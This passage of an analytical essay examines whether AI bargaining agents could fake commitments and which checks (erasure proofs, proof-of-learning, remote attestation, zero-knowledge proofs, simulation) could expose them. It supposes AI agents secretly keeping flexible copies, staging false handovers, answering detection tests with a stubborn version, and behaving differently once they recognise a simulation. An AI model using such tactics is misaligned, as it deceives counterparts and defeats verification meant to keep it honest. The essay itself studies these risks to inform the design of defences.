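In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The programs played the same repeated game and another in which two players collect coins on a grid. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage the agents could study their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped, including misleading code.

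The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. They tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the other agents did, and only they made much use of feints (programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead). The honest agents lost a few points to the deceptive and purely score-seeking ones, and often wrote defences against what they had seen in the opponent's last program.

Deception would not necessarily die out. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate populations in which successful types of agent become more common. In the repeated game, both an honest population and a deceptive one were stable, so the outcome depended on which types were common at the start. In the coin game, the purely score-seeking agents took over.

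The agents had fewer ways to cheat than the creators of tokens do. The program an agent submitted was always the one that ran, and it fully controlled the agent's moves, so an agent could mislead only through what the code appeared to do. Each program also bound its agent for only ten rounds of the repeated game, and then the agent could write a new one. The opponent could then respond to what had happened, and programs read each other's code less after the first stage. In a single game of Chicken, Ben would have only the code to judge by.

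## Could an AI system fake changing itself or handing over to a successor?

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the program an agent submitted was always the one that played. An AI system bargaining outside such a game could show the other side a program that really refuses to give way, while keeping another version that would give way. There seems to be no published case of an AI system doing this to win a bargain, but it would take only ordinary software operations.

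### How the two acts would work

Suppose an AI purchasing agent would pay up to $20,000 for the house and wants the seller to believe that it can't go above $16,000. In a staged self-modification, it first saves a copy of itself, then retrains itself to refuse any price above $16,000 and invites the seller to examine the result. The seller can test it with any offer, and its refusals will be genuine because the retrained version really won't pay more. The agent needs the saved copy only if the seller holds out, in which case it loads the copy and pays $17,000.

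The agent may not even need a full copy. Low-rank adaptation, a common way of retraining large models, can store the changes in a small add-on file, and leaving out the file restores the original model. The agent could also make outside arrangements before the change, such as telling another program to buy the house for $17,000 if there is no deal by Friday. The retrained agent might not know about them.

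In a false handover, the agent builds a separate successor that will never pay more than $16,000 and announces that it is now in charge. The successor does refuse higher prices, but the agent has kept the password to the company's bank account and can pay the seller itself. The agent may also be able to shut down the successor and start one that will pay more. If the successor refuses only because its budget is $16,000, the agent can send it more money. A director who gives a human officer secret instructions has similar options, but an AI system can make a new delegate much faster.

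An AI system could fake either a change to itself or a handover to a successor because software can be copied. When Ann throws away her only steering wheel, Ben can see that she has nothing left to steer with. But copying a program doesn't use up the original or leave a mark on it, so the seller can't learn whether a flexible version exists by studying the stubborn one, however closely. To show that none exists, the agent would have to account for every disk it could have reached.

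### What can an agent prove about deletion?

An agent can prove that one particular device no longer holds a copy. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described the first software method for this, called a proof of secure erasure. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) explains that such proofs are useful when a device changes owners, because the old owner wants to remove private data and the new owner wants to know that no malicious software remains.

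Suppose the device has exactly one gigabyte of memory. The verifier fills it with a gigabyte of random data, which can't be compressed, and asks for a checksum of all of it. The verifier sends the key for calculating the checksum only after the data, so the device can't compute the checksum as the data arrive and then discard them. If the device reserves even one megabyte for its old program, it will be missing eight million random bits and will have almost no chance of answering correctly.

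The device could still cheat by getting another computer to store the data and calculate the answer. Most protocols therefore assume that the device is cut off from outside help during the test, which *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes as hard to enforce for wireless devices. The survey adds that Perito and Tsudik gave only an informal proof of security. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that are provably secure even if the device has a helper, as long as communication with the helper is relatively slow. These protocols time the device's answers, so the delay would reveal that it had consulted a distant computer.

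Erasure proofs already work on small devices. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) added them to simple embedded processors with 0.4% more hardware, and the device produced a proof in a fraction of a second. But the verifier has to know how much memory the device has, and the proof covers only that device. The purchasing agent could first upload a copy of itself elsewhere and then pass an erasure test.

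An agent can't send any message that proves it has no other copies of ordinary data, because it could make a second copy first and still produce the same certificate of deletion. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam avoided this problem in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) by storing encrypted information in quantum states, which the recipient can't copy without knowing how they were prepared. The recipient deletes the message by making a measurement that destroys it, and the results serve as the certificate. After giving a valid certificate, the recipient can't recover the message even with the key.

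This wouldn't help the purchasing agent, because the certificate is proof only to the person who prepared the states. An agent that stored itself in this form could have prepared two sets. Even if the seller supplied the model, the agent would have to convert it into ordinary numbers to run it on today's computers, and could then copy those numbers. The mathematics of certified deletion is sound, but deleting a working AI model this way is still a thought experiment.

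### Can an agent prove how it was trained?

The seller may also want evidence that the retraining happened as described, with no hidden trigger that makes the agent accept a higher price. *Proof-of-Learning*, by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), proposed that developers save the model at regular intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. A verifier can then repeat some of the steps and check that each saved version leads to the next. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the results never match exactly and the verifier has to allow a margin of error.

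A forger can exploit that margin. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), by Fang, Jia and colleagues, describes fake records that pass the check under various settings and take much less computation to make than earlier forgeries. The team, which included several people who had worked on the original proposal, concluded that nobody could design a provably robust check of this kind without a better theory of how deep learning works.

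Newer methods avoid the margin of error but require more computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer records how it rounded certain numbers, so that an auditor can reproduce the training exactly on a different type of graphics card. This worked for models with up to 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The auditor has to repeat the training, which may be practical for a brief retraining but not for a large model trained from scratch.

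Cryptographic proofs save the verifier this work. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which checking a proof took about a tenth of a second, however long the training was. Producing the proof took at least 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a retraining of 1,000 steps would take more than ten days to prove, and a full training run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger than that network, so proofs of this kind are far from practical for the largest systems.

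Even a perfect proof of training would show only where the stubborn version came from, not that the agent had deleted the flexible one. Proof-of-learning requires the trainer to keep the flexible version, because the record of a retraining starts with the earlier model. An agent that shows the seller this record also shows him that it can reverse the change.

### Is the seller still dealing with the version he examined?

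An agent that has kept its old version may secretly switch back to it. Companies that sell access to AI models could also swap models unnoticed, because customers see only the replies and can't easily tell which model wrote them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found resellers whose models didn't seem to be the ones advertised. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its replies matched the typical behaviour of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open model.

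Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect such swaps in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The hardest to detect were swaps between a model and a compressed version of itself, which stores the same parameters less precisely. Programs trained to tell the two models' writing apart were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reached about 98% for unrelated models. A statistical comparison of replies could detect some swaps to a compressed model, but it did no better than chance when the provider used the substitute for only a fifth of requests.

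Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word is more sensitive, but it requires a trusted copy of the model, and four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025 didn't reveal these probabilities. Cai and colleagues considered remote attestation the most robust option. In remote attestation, protected hardware signs a statement about the program it is running, though providers have to agree to it.

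More recent tests are very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to make simple choices, such as picking a number at random. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and this pattern helps identify it. An audit used 250 requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. It detected most complete swaps among 16 models, including swaps between models in the same family. But harmless changes, such as different background instructions, could also make an unchanged model fail the test.

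These tests are better at catching a dishonest reseller than a dishonest bargainer. A reseller has to substitute the cheap model often to save much money, while a bargainer may need its old version only for the final offer. If an agent randomly used its old version for one message in 1,000, a test of 250 messages would miss it 78% of the time. A careful agent wouldn't choose at random. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller may recognise the test questions and send them to the advertised model. The purchasing agent could likewise use its stubborn version to answer every question about numbers and colours, and switch only when the seller is about to walk away.

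### Building the successor together

The other side could also help build the successor instead of examining it afterwards. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about AI, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AI systems to a trade or merger between two companies. The AI systems could create a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and then give it everything they own. Each would only have to check the new system during its construction. This seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

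In later discussions, Dai and others worked out the procedure in more detail:

1. The two agents agree on a design for the successor.
2. They build it from scratch in a place that both can watch.
3. Each transfers its money, equipment and other resources to the successor.
4. The original agents shut down.

One agent might transfer its resources while the other doesn't. To guard against this, they can program the successor to cooperate only if both transfer, and otherwise to act exactly as the agent that transferred would have. Then neither agent loses anything by transferring first. A single agent could bind itself the same way, by letting the other side watch it build its replacement.

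Joint construction has two advantages over inspection. First, the observers see the agreed program go into the machine, so they don't have to trust an existing agent to reveal the code it is really running. An erasure proof could help by showing that the machine was empty to begin with. Second, and more importantly, the transfer of resources makes leftover copies less dangerous. A copy of Ann at home can't swerve if the successor is alone in the car. The other side then only has to prove that no copy controls anything that matters, which is easier to check than whether a copy exists anywhere, because bank accounts and property usually have records.

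But the records may be incomplete, and an agent could hide some of its money before the transfer. Knowledge is also hard to hand over, since an agent that gives its successor a password still knows it. The successor would have to choose a new password and keep it secret.

Joint construction also doesn't stop an agent from changing something in its surroundings beforehand, a loophole described in Anni Leskelä's 2020 essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. Suppose two agents merge to share a warehouse, but one has already paid a contractor to change the locks next month. The successor contains exactly the agreed code and owns everything the agents had, yet the side that paid the contractor will still get the warehouse. Leskelä says that ruling out such changes would take a lot of resources. She also thinks that requiring agents to hide nothing relevant would be impossibly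 strict, because even tiny differences in what they know could matter.

Joint construction is also a poor way to make a threat. Leskelä notes that if the other side has to help verify a commitment, that side may refuse when the commitment would be used against it. Two agents that both gain from a merger have a reason to watch carefully, but the seller has no reason to help build a buyer that will never pay more than $16,000.

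Nobody has yet built a successor that combines two AI systems as Dai proposes. Moving money and erasing a small device are routine, but the agents would also have to understand what they were building. If the successor learns its behaviour, they would have to watch its training. Neither side could safely let the other control the training alone, because a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that later tests won't find. Leskelä suggests that a delegate trained openly for one negotiation might be easier to trust, but carrying out the deal may still require a more capable agent. She also considers having several AI systems jointly build a much more powerful one to judge whether their commitments are sincere, though it might cost more to run than they would gain.

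In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI system whose overseers can shut down or change it and its successors seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't under the same control. The purchasing agent faces a similar problem even if it is completely honest. It could delete every copy it knows about and give its whole budget to a stubborn successor, but the company could still restore the old agent from a backup. The handover binds the company only if the company gives up its power to reverse it.

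## Which checks could expose a fake, and what do they leave unproved?

Suppose the AI purchasing agent again tells the seller that it can't pay more than $16,000 for the house, and the company publishes the agent's program to prove it. Reviewing the code can help the seller understand that program, but the company may be running a different one.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is designed to catch that substitution. It uses hardware that can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that would work like this for the house:

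1. The company publishes the program. The seller calculates its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. The company loads the program into the enclave, and the hardware calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The program receives the seller's offer, writes a reply and gives the hardware a hash of both.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the two hashes, with a key that the company can't get at.
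5. The seller checks the signature against a certificate from the hardware's maker or the cloud company, and compares both hashes with his own.

If the company has changed the program, the reply or the statement, one of these comparisons fails.

Jin and colleagues used this method to prove that a developer had run a "guardrail", a filter that screens what an AI agent says or does. Only the filter has to be public, so the developer can keep the agent's instructions secret. They tested the method on Amazon's cloud with agents based on GPT-5.1. To simulate a cheating developer, they altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100, and verification caught every change.

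The protected version took 25–38% longer to run the filters and write replies, and each signature added about a tenth of a second. It also needed a machine that cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though that expense would be negligible for a company buying a house.

The purchasing agent could use the same design, with a filter that blocks any payment above $16,000. But Jin and colleagues warn that proving a filter ran doesn't prove safety. One of their filters recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study a public filter to learn what gets past it. A price limit is easier to program than a judgement about safety, but it can have similar gaps. For example, the agent might pay $16,000 for the house and $1,000 for the curtains, and the filter would allow both payments. An agent that can run its own commands inside the enclave might also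 find a way around the filter.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware, which the industry calls a trusted execution environment (TEE). In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues forged valid attestations with equipment that cost less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a blockchain company that uses TEEs, argues that an attestation shows which code is running but often not who has physical control of the machine. This matters for feigned commitments because the machine may belong to the bargainer who wants to fake one.

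The seller could insist on a machine in a guarded data centre. On the Amazon system that Jin and colleagues used, Amazon vouches for the program, so the seller has to trust Amazon as he would an escrow holder. That seems reasonable for a house sale, since Amazon has little to gain from helping the buyer, but it may not be for a government. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake.

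Even a sound attestation covers only one running copy of the program. The company could start a second copy without the filter, or a director could call the seller and offer $17,000. The arrangement would be stronger if the program created the key to a payment account inside the enclave and never revealed it. If the code has no way to export the key or accept an upgrade, the attestation shows that only this program can spend that money, but not that the company has no other account.

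### Proofs, audits and notaries

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It can show which program produced a reply without relying on special hardware. Allen and colleagues explain that a company can publish a hash of its model's parameters and later prove that a reply came from a model with exactly those parameters, without revealing them.

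The main drawback is the amount of computation these proofs need. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a proof took about a minute for simple networks with some 18 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VET Your Agent* that such proofs multiply the computation needed to run a program by between 100 and 10,000, compared with at most 1.3 for protected hardware. It would be practical to prove that a short program compared a price with $16,000, but not to prove every step of a large model's negotiation.

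Secrecy also limits what the seller learns. If he has only the hash of a hidden model, he can tell whether the model has changed, but not whether it will hold out. An auditor with access to the model could test it and publish the results with its hash. In a scheme by Schnabl and colleagues (2025), which Jin and colleagues summarise, users can verify that the model they are talking to has passed a security audit. Retraining the model changes its hash, so the company can't get a stubborn version approved and then pass off a softer one as the same model. But a model with a hidden backdoor could still pass the audit.

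Many agents use a model that belongs to another company, which may not offer attestations or proofs. For these agents, Grigor and colleagues recommend a notary, a separate computer that takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent and the model's provider. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a record that the agent's operator can't alter. With a notary, the first reply in a conversation typically took 15–80% longer, and the 32nd took roughly two to eight times as long. A trading agent they built this way took about six seconds per decision, which would be fast enough for most negotiations.

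Whoever runs the agent's computer can still withhold replies, delay them or present old ones as new. Suppose the agent refuses $17,000 in seven runs out of ten. The company could show the seller those seven refusals, each with a genuine proof, and withhold the other three replies. If the seller includes a fresh random number in his offer, the company can't reuse last week's refusal, but it can still run the agent several times on the new offer and pass on the reply it likes best.

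| Successful check | What it proves about the program | What it proves about the running copy | What it proves about control of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | It matches the published code | It produced this reply | Nothing, unless the program holds the only key to something that matters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | It matches a published hash | It produced this reply | Nothing |
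| Audit tied to a hash | It passed certain tests | Nothing, unless an attestation or proof shows the same hash | Nothing |
| Notary's record | Nothing beyond what the provider says about its model | The named provider sent this reply | Nothing |

### Simulating the moment of decision

Knowing exactly which program Ann is running doesn't tell Ben what it will do under pressure if the program is a model that learned its behaviour. He could find out by running a copy of it in a simulated game where he keeps going. If the copy swerves, Ann's claim is false.

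*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) works out when such a test is worth paying for. In its main example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company share a $50,000 profit. If it isn't, the company takes everything. Without a test, she expects to be cheated and keeps her money in the bank.

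If Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is also a stable outcome in which the company cheats only 7% of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Some cheating remains because she doesn't pay for the simulation every time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation allows an outcome that is better for both sides in a broad class of games where distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle.

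In Chicken, a reliable test protects Ben from fake commitments, but it can also harm him by making real ones more rewarding for Ann. If she knows that he will always simulate her program and respond to what he sees, she does best to submit one that really goes straight, so he has to swerve. This removes the stable outcome he would prefer, in which she swerves. Simulation also removes an outcome in which both gamble and sometimes crash, so Ben may end up better or worse off, depending on how they would otherwise have played.

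The test works only if Ann's program can't tell the simulation from the real game. A simulated crash doesn't harm her, so a flexible program that recognises the simulation should go straight in it and swerve when the danger is real. Kovařík and colleagues expect simulations to become harder to disguise as situations get more complicated and AI agents more capable. For example, a purchasing agent could look up whether the house is really for sale. They also note that the other side might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it, so Ben may need an attestation as well as a simulation.

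DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, design programs that simulate one another, and those simulations can contain further simulations. A program that knew which level it was on could behave well in the simulations and cheat in the real game, so the design withholds that information. Withholding it is feasible for a short program that sees only its inputs, but much harder for an agent that can search the internet.

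Simulation can also reveal too much. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two business partners, one of whom keeps her profits in a password-protected account. If the other can easily simulate her, he can learn the password and steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to work with him, which leaves both worse off.

### Revealing evidence only on certain conditions

An honest agent may therefore refuse an inspection that would prove its claim. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries in a dispute over territory. One has a strong army, but its rival thinks the army is probably weak and offers too little. Inspectors could correct the mistake, but they would also discover a weak point in the country's defences, which the rival could then attack. The country keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war.

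Their solution is conditional disclosure. The country binds itself to admit the inspectors only if the rival has bound itself to a peaceful division and won't exploit what the inspectors find. If the rival's device doesn't meet this condition, the country reveals nothing and punishes the rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect if the others combined to punish it. That includes efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, even when the ability to disclose unconditionally would not prevent a war.

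A buyer whose real limit is $16,500 may end up paying more if he simply shows that limit to the seller. Conditional disclosure could help him, because his program would reveal the limit only to a seller's program that can't raise its price in response.

However, the theorem assumes that the devices bind the agents and that nobody can disclose false information, so it doesn't show how to detect a fake. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent may struggle to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour. They suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure digital box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies would report only what each side's device allows, and the box would delete its contents if one tried to pass on anything else. Both sides would need to trust the box and know that the copies inside match the agents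 outside.

### Checking afterwards

Some promises need no inspection in advance, because anyone watching can see whether the agent keeps them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses such promises to find "safe" improvements to a game, which leave no player worse off. That guarantee depends on assumptions, such as that players play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

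In their main example, two countries dispute a sea route that melting ice has opened. If both rely on diplomacy, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. The countries agree to make their choices on paper instead, and to act afterwards in a way that turns each payoff v into

0.6v + 2.

The countries can do this by drawing lots among different ways of dividing the route and settling the dispute. The payoffs of 2, 5 and 0 become 3.2, 5 and 2. By the same rule −10 becomes −4, though the paper gives −5.5. Each country has the same reasons as before to be tough or to give way, so both should make the same choices. Neither does worse than it would have done.

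Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game, and a computer can quickly work out whether a game has an improvement of this kind. They also study "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions. Deciding whether any disarmament would safely improve a game is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. In a third scheme, players reveal what they would have done and then do something better. If everyone can do this credibly, a safe improvement exists whenever one of the outcomes they might otherwise have reached was inefficient. But an agent that can fake a commitment might also lie about what it would have done.

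Detecting a broken promise doesn't undo it, so these schemes rely on courts or damage to reputation to make players keep their word. They are much less useful against Ann's claim that she can't swerve, because a successful bluff in Chicken produces the same outcome as a true claim. After-the-fact checks work better for a promise such as never paying any seller more than $16,000, because a single sale record could show that the buyer broke it.

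### How much should a pass or a failure change Ben's mind?

Suppose 20% of drivers who claim to be bound are telling the truth. Ben has a check that passes 99% of real commitments and 10% of fakes. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

| Result of the check | Bound drivers | Flexible drivers | Chance that a driver with this result is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 198 | 80 | 198/278, or about 71% |
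| Fail | 2 | 720 | 2/722, or about 0.3% |

In the original game of Chicken, Ben should swerve if the chance that Ann is bound is above 18%. Before the check it is 20%, so he would swerve anyway, and a pass only makes him more confident. A failure lowers the chance to 0.3%, so he should keep going. With the AI auditor, a pass changed his best move because genuine programs were rarer.

The check is worth a lot to him. Without it, he swerves every time and gets −1. With it, he swerves in 278 meetings out of 1,000, wins 720 and crashes in two, for an average of

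(−278 + 720 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.42.

The two crashes are with drivers who were really bound but failed the check.

These results depend heavily on how many fakes pass. If flexible drivers learn what the check doesn't cover and 90% of them pass, a pass raises the chance that Ann is bound from 20% to only 22%. Ben then averages −0.86, hardly better than with no check. Rehearsing in private has a similar effect, since a fake with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten.

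A second check helps only if it can catch fakes that the first one missed. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are unrelated to the first's, passing both raises the chance that Ann is bound from about 71% to 96%. But if the 80 fakes that passed the first check all rely on something outside the program, such as a second set of controls, another inspection of the program would pass all 80 again, and the chance would stay at about 71%.

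## Is faking cheaper than binding for an AI system?

For an AI system, the binding device usually costs very little. Most of the cost of a real commitment comes from losing the freedom to back down. Suppose the purchasing agent offers $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to its company, and there is a 10% chance that the seller will hold out for $17,000. If he does, a flexible agent pays the $17,000 and still gains $3,000, while a bound agent loses the deal. Binding the agent therefore costs the company $300 on average, not counting the device. In Chicken, a 10% chance that the other side holds out lowers a bound Ann's expected payoff by 0.9 units, because a crash leaves her nine units worse off than swerving.

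The table applies this to six methods. Entries marked "est." are rough guesses. The measured figures come from Jin and colleagues for protected hardware, Miao and colleagues for tests that detect a swapped model, and Chuang and colleagues for forged attestations.

| Method | Cost of a real commitment | Cost of a fake | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Not available, since words alone rarely bind | Under 1 cent (est.) | No check exists |
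| Limit on authority | $300, if nobody can raise the limit in time | Under 1 cent (est.) | A few minutes if there is a written rule (est.), otherwise no check exists |
| Published code | $300, plus a few dollars to write the program (est.) | $10–$1,000 for a decoy that passes review (est.) | $1–$1,000, depending on the reviewer (est.) |
| Change to itself | $300, plus $10–$1,000 for retraining (est.) | The same retraining, plus up to $50 a month to store the old version (est.) | 0.3–4.8 cents to test for a swap, but no test rules out a hidden copy |
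| Bond of $5,000 | $300, plus $20 a month in lost interest (est.) | $20 a month, plus the price of a secret refund (est.) | Almost nothing to read a smart contract (est.), but no general check for side payments |
| Attested program | $300, plus 19 cents an hour | 19 cents an hour and a second way to pay, or under $1,000 of equipment to forge attestations | 5 milliseconds of computing per signature, plus a review of the code |

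For most of these devices, the real and fake versions cost about the same to build, so a fake saves most of the $300. But if the seller discovers the fake and gets $17,000, the company ends up $900 worse off than a successful bluffer would on average. Faking is then cheaper than binding unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. If exposure also costs the company $9,000 in later deals, that threshold falls to about 3%.

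### What makes a bluff cheap for software

People may give themselves away when they lie. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, pointed out that a blush can be embarrassing at the time, but being known to blush is a great advantage where others have to trust you. A program doesn't blush, so an honest program can't gain trust this way.

The difference between AI systems and people may be smaller than it seems, because people are not very good at reading one another. Binmore (2006) rejects the idea that involuntary expressions reliably reveal how someone will behave. In experiments by Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, students chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma while sitting in full view of one another. They chose habitual defectors more often than habitual cooperators. Only 27 of the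 234 participants cooperated in most of the opening rounds, so the size of this bias is uncertain, but the students clearly had no reliable way to spot defectors.

Copying gives software a bigger advantage. Besides keeping a flexible version of itself in reserve, an agent can reuse the same bluff on many listeners, while a human bluffer has to perform it again each time. A decoy program that costs $1,000 to write is expensive for one house sale, but it costs only 10 cents per listener if a company uses it in 10,000 negotiations.

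### New names at little cost

A bluffer who expects to meet the same people again risks her reputation, unless she can come back under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a large community whose members meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma, and can see the past behaviour attached to each name.

If names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers have to let veterans sometimes take advantage of them. These "dues" discourage members from cheating and starting again, but honest newcomers are exploited too.

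Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. By their formula, dues waste about 5% of the possible gains if members stay for ten rounds on average, and about 14% if they stay for four. Names that are easy to replace therefore do more damage among short-lived participants, and many AI agents exist for only one task.

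Dues would be especially harmful in Chicken. Ben would naturally impose them by ignoring any claim from a driver he doesn't know, but then a newcomer who really is bound crashes. An entry fee avoids this, but Friedman and Resnick note that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poorer honest people.

They preferred to give each person a single pseudonym per community that can't be replaced. An intermediary would check the person's real identity and sign the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Anyone who used an ordinary name instead would look suspicious. The pseudonym is a commitment device because its owner can't escape a bad record.

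This scheme requires each participant to have one real identity, which AI agents lack. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain that anyone can copy an agent's model or password, and that nothing then distinguishes the copies. They cite figures that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent can publish a signed "agent card" describing its skills and its operator, but no outsider verifies the description.

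Tying an agent's record to its owner seems more promising. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft standard that links an agent's credentials to a responsible person or organisation, though its section on security is still unwritten. Under this system, a company that wanted a clean record would need a new legal identity, which costs more than a new username. In *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, Güth and Kliemt (2004) argued that good conduct online survives only if others can detect it, which leaves room for a business that tracks conduct for a fee. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a bad record harms an AI agent.

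### What makes a bluff expensive for software

Software agents usually leave records. If an agent tells a seller that it has deleted its old version, its log may show that it saved a copy first. But the company normally holds the log, so the seller may see it only if a court or trading platform demands it. The records can also be hard to piece together. Otsuka and colleagues note that under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, each tool may keep its own log, with nothing linking those logs to the original request.

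A listener can also question the same agent repeatedly. A human negotiator would remember her first answer and become wary, but a model with no memory of earlier conversations can be asked the same question 200 times without noticing the repetition. If it has a 2% chance of revealing the fake each time, there is a 98% chance that it will do so at least once. One odd answer isn't proof, because models sometimes make mistakes about themselves, and the company can limit the number of questions. Questioning is also useless if the agent doesn't know about the fake, for example because a director has kept the flexible copy.

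When copies of an AI system use the same bluff, exposing one can expose them all. Suppose each negotiation carries a 0.1% chance of exposure. A human who bluffs once will almost certainly get away with it, but if 1,000 copies each try the same bluff, there is a 63% chance that at least one is exposed. If sellers share what they learn and know that the copies have the same owner, the other bluffs fail too. Shared keys and unverified agent cards make it harder to tell that the copies have the same owner, so better identification would make large-scale bluffing riskier.

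### How honest agents and mimics can coexist

Frank was interested in people who bind themselves through their feelings. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating can be trusted with a deal that offers a chance to cheat. Akdeniz and van Veelen develop the same idea in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (2021) and stress that such feelings can evolve only if others can tell who has them. They add that commitment doesn't always serve the common good, since a person known to reject unfair offers may simply get a larger share.

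Cheats benefit from imitating honest people because others want to deal with honest people. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* summarises what limits the number of cheats in Frank's model. If everyone could recognise cheats without effort, cheats could deal only with one another and would die out. But scrutiny takes effort, so honest people don't investigate everyone, and some cheats survive.

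In an invented example, two honest partners earn $10 each and two cheats earn $3 each. When a cheat meets an honest partner, the cheat gets $15 and the partner gets nothing. An honest person can spend $1 to guarantee an honest partner, which leaves her with $9. If she doesn't check, her average earnings are $10 times the share of the population that is honest, so checking is worth $1 when that share is below 90%.

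When honest people make up more than 90% of the population, nobody checks for cheats, so cheats earn more than honest people and their numbers grow. When the honest share is below 90%, honest people check and earn $9, while cheats are left to deal with one another and earn $3. The population therefore settles at 10% cheats. If checking cost $2, it would settle at 20% cheats.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) disputes part of Frank's theory. It accepts that emotions can commit people in assurance games, such as the stag hunt, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. The balance between checking and cheating doesn't depend on emotions, however, because it requires only that fakers benefit when nobody checks and that checking takes some time or resources.

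The ability to detect cheats can also change. In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) modelled a population in which people's preferences and their means of getting information both evolve. *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness* extends this approach with the observation that people talk about whichever type is rare, which makes that type easier to detect.

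### When should Ben pay for a check?

The same reasoning gives exact numbers in Chicken. Suppose that Ben normally yields to drivers who claim to be bound, and that for 0.1 units he can buy a check that is always right. Yielding to a fake costs him 2 units, because he gets −1 when he could have had +1. If a share f of claims are fake, a check saves him 2f on average, so it is worth buying when

2f > 0.1,

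or when more than 5% of claims are fake.

A flexible Ann has to decide whether to bluff. Assume that if she makes no claim, both drivers swerve and get 0. If she bluffs and Ben doesn't check, she gets 1. If he checks, he keeps going, and she swerves for −1 and also pays a penalty P. When Ben checks a share q of claims, bluffing earns her an average of

(1 − q) − (1 + P)q = 1 − (2 + P)q.

Ben therefore deters her if he checks more than 1/(2 + P) of claims, where P is the penalty. With no penalty he would have to check more than half of them, and with a penalty of 8, more than a tenth.

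If Ben checked more often than this, nobody would bluff and he would be wasting his money. If he checked less often, every flexible driver would bluff and he would want to check every claim. In the stable outcome, he checks just often enough to make Ann indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing, and just enough drivers bluff to make him indifferent between checking and not checking.

| Cost of a check | Penalty for a caught faker | Share of claims that are fake | Share of claims Ben checks |
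|---|---|---|---|
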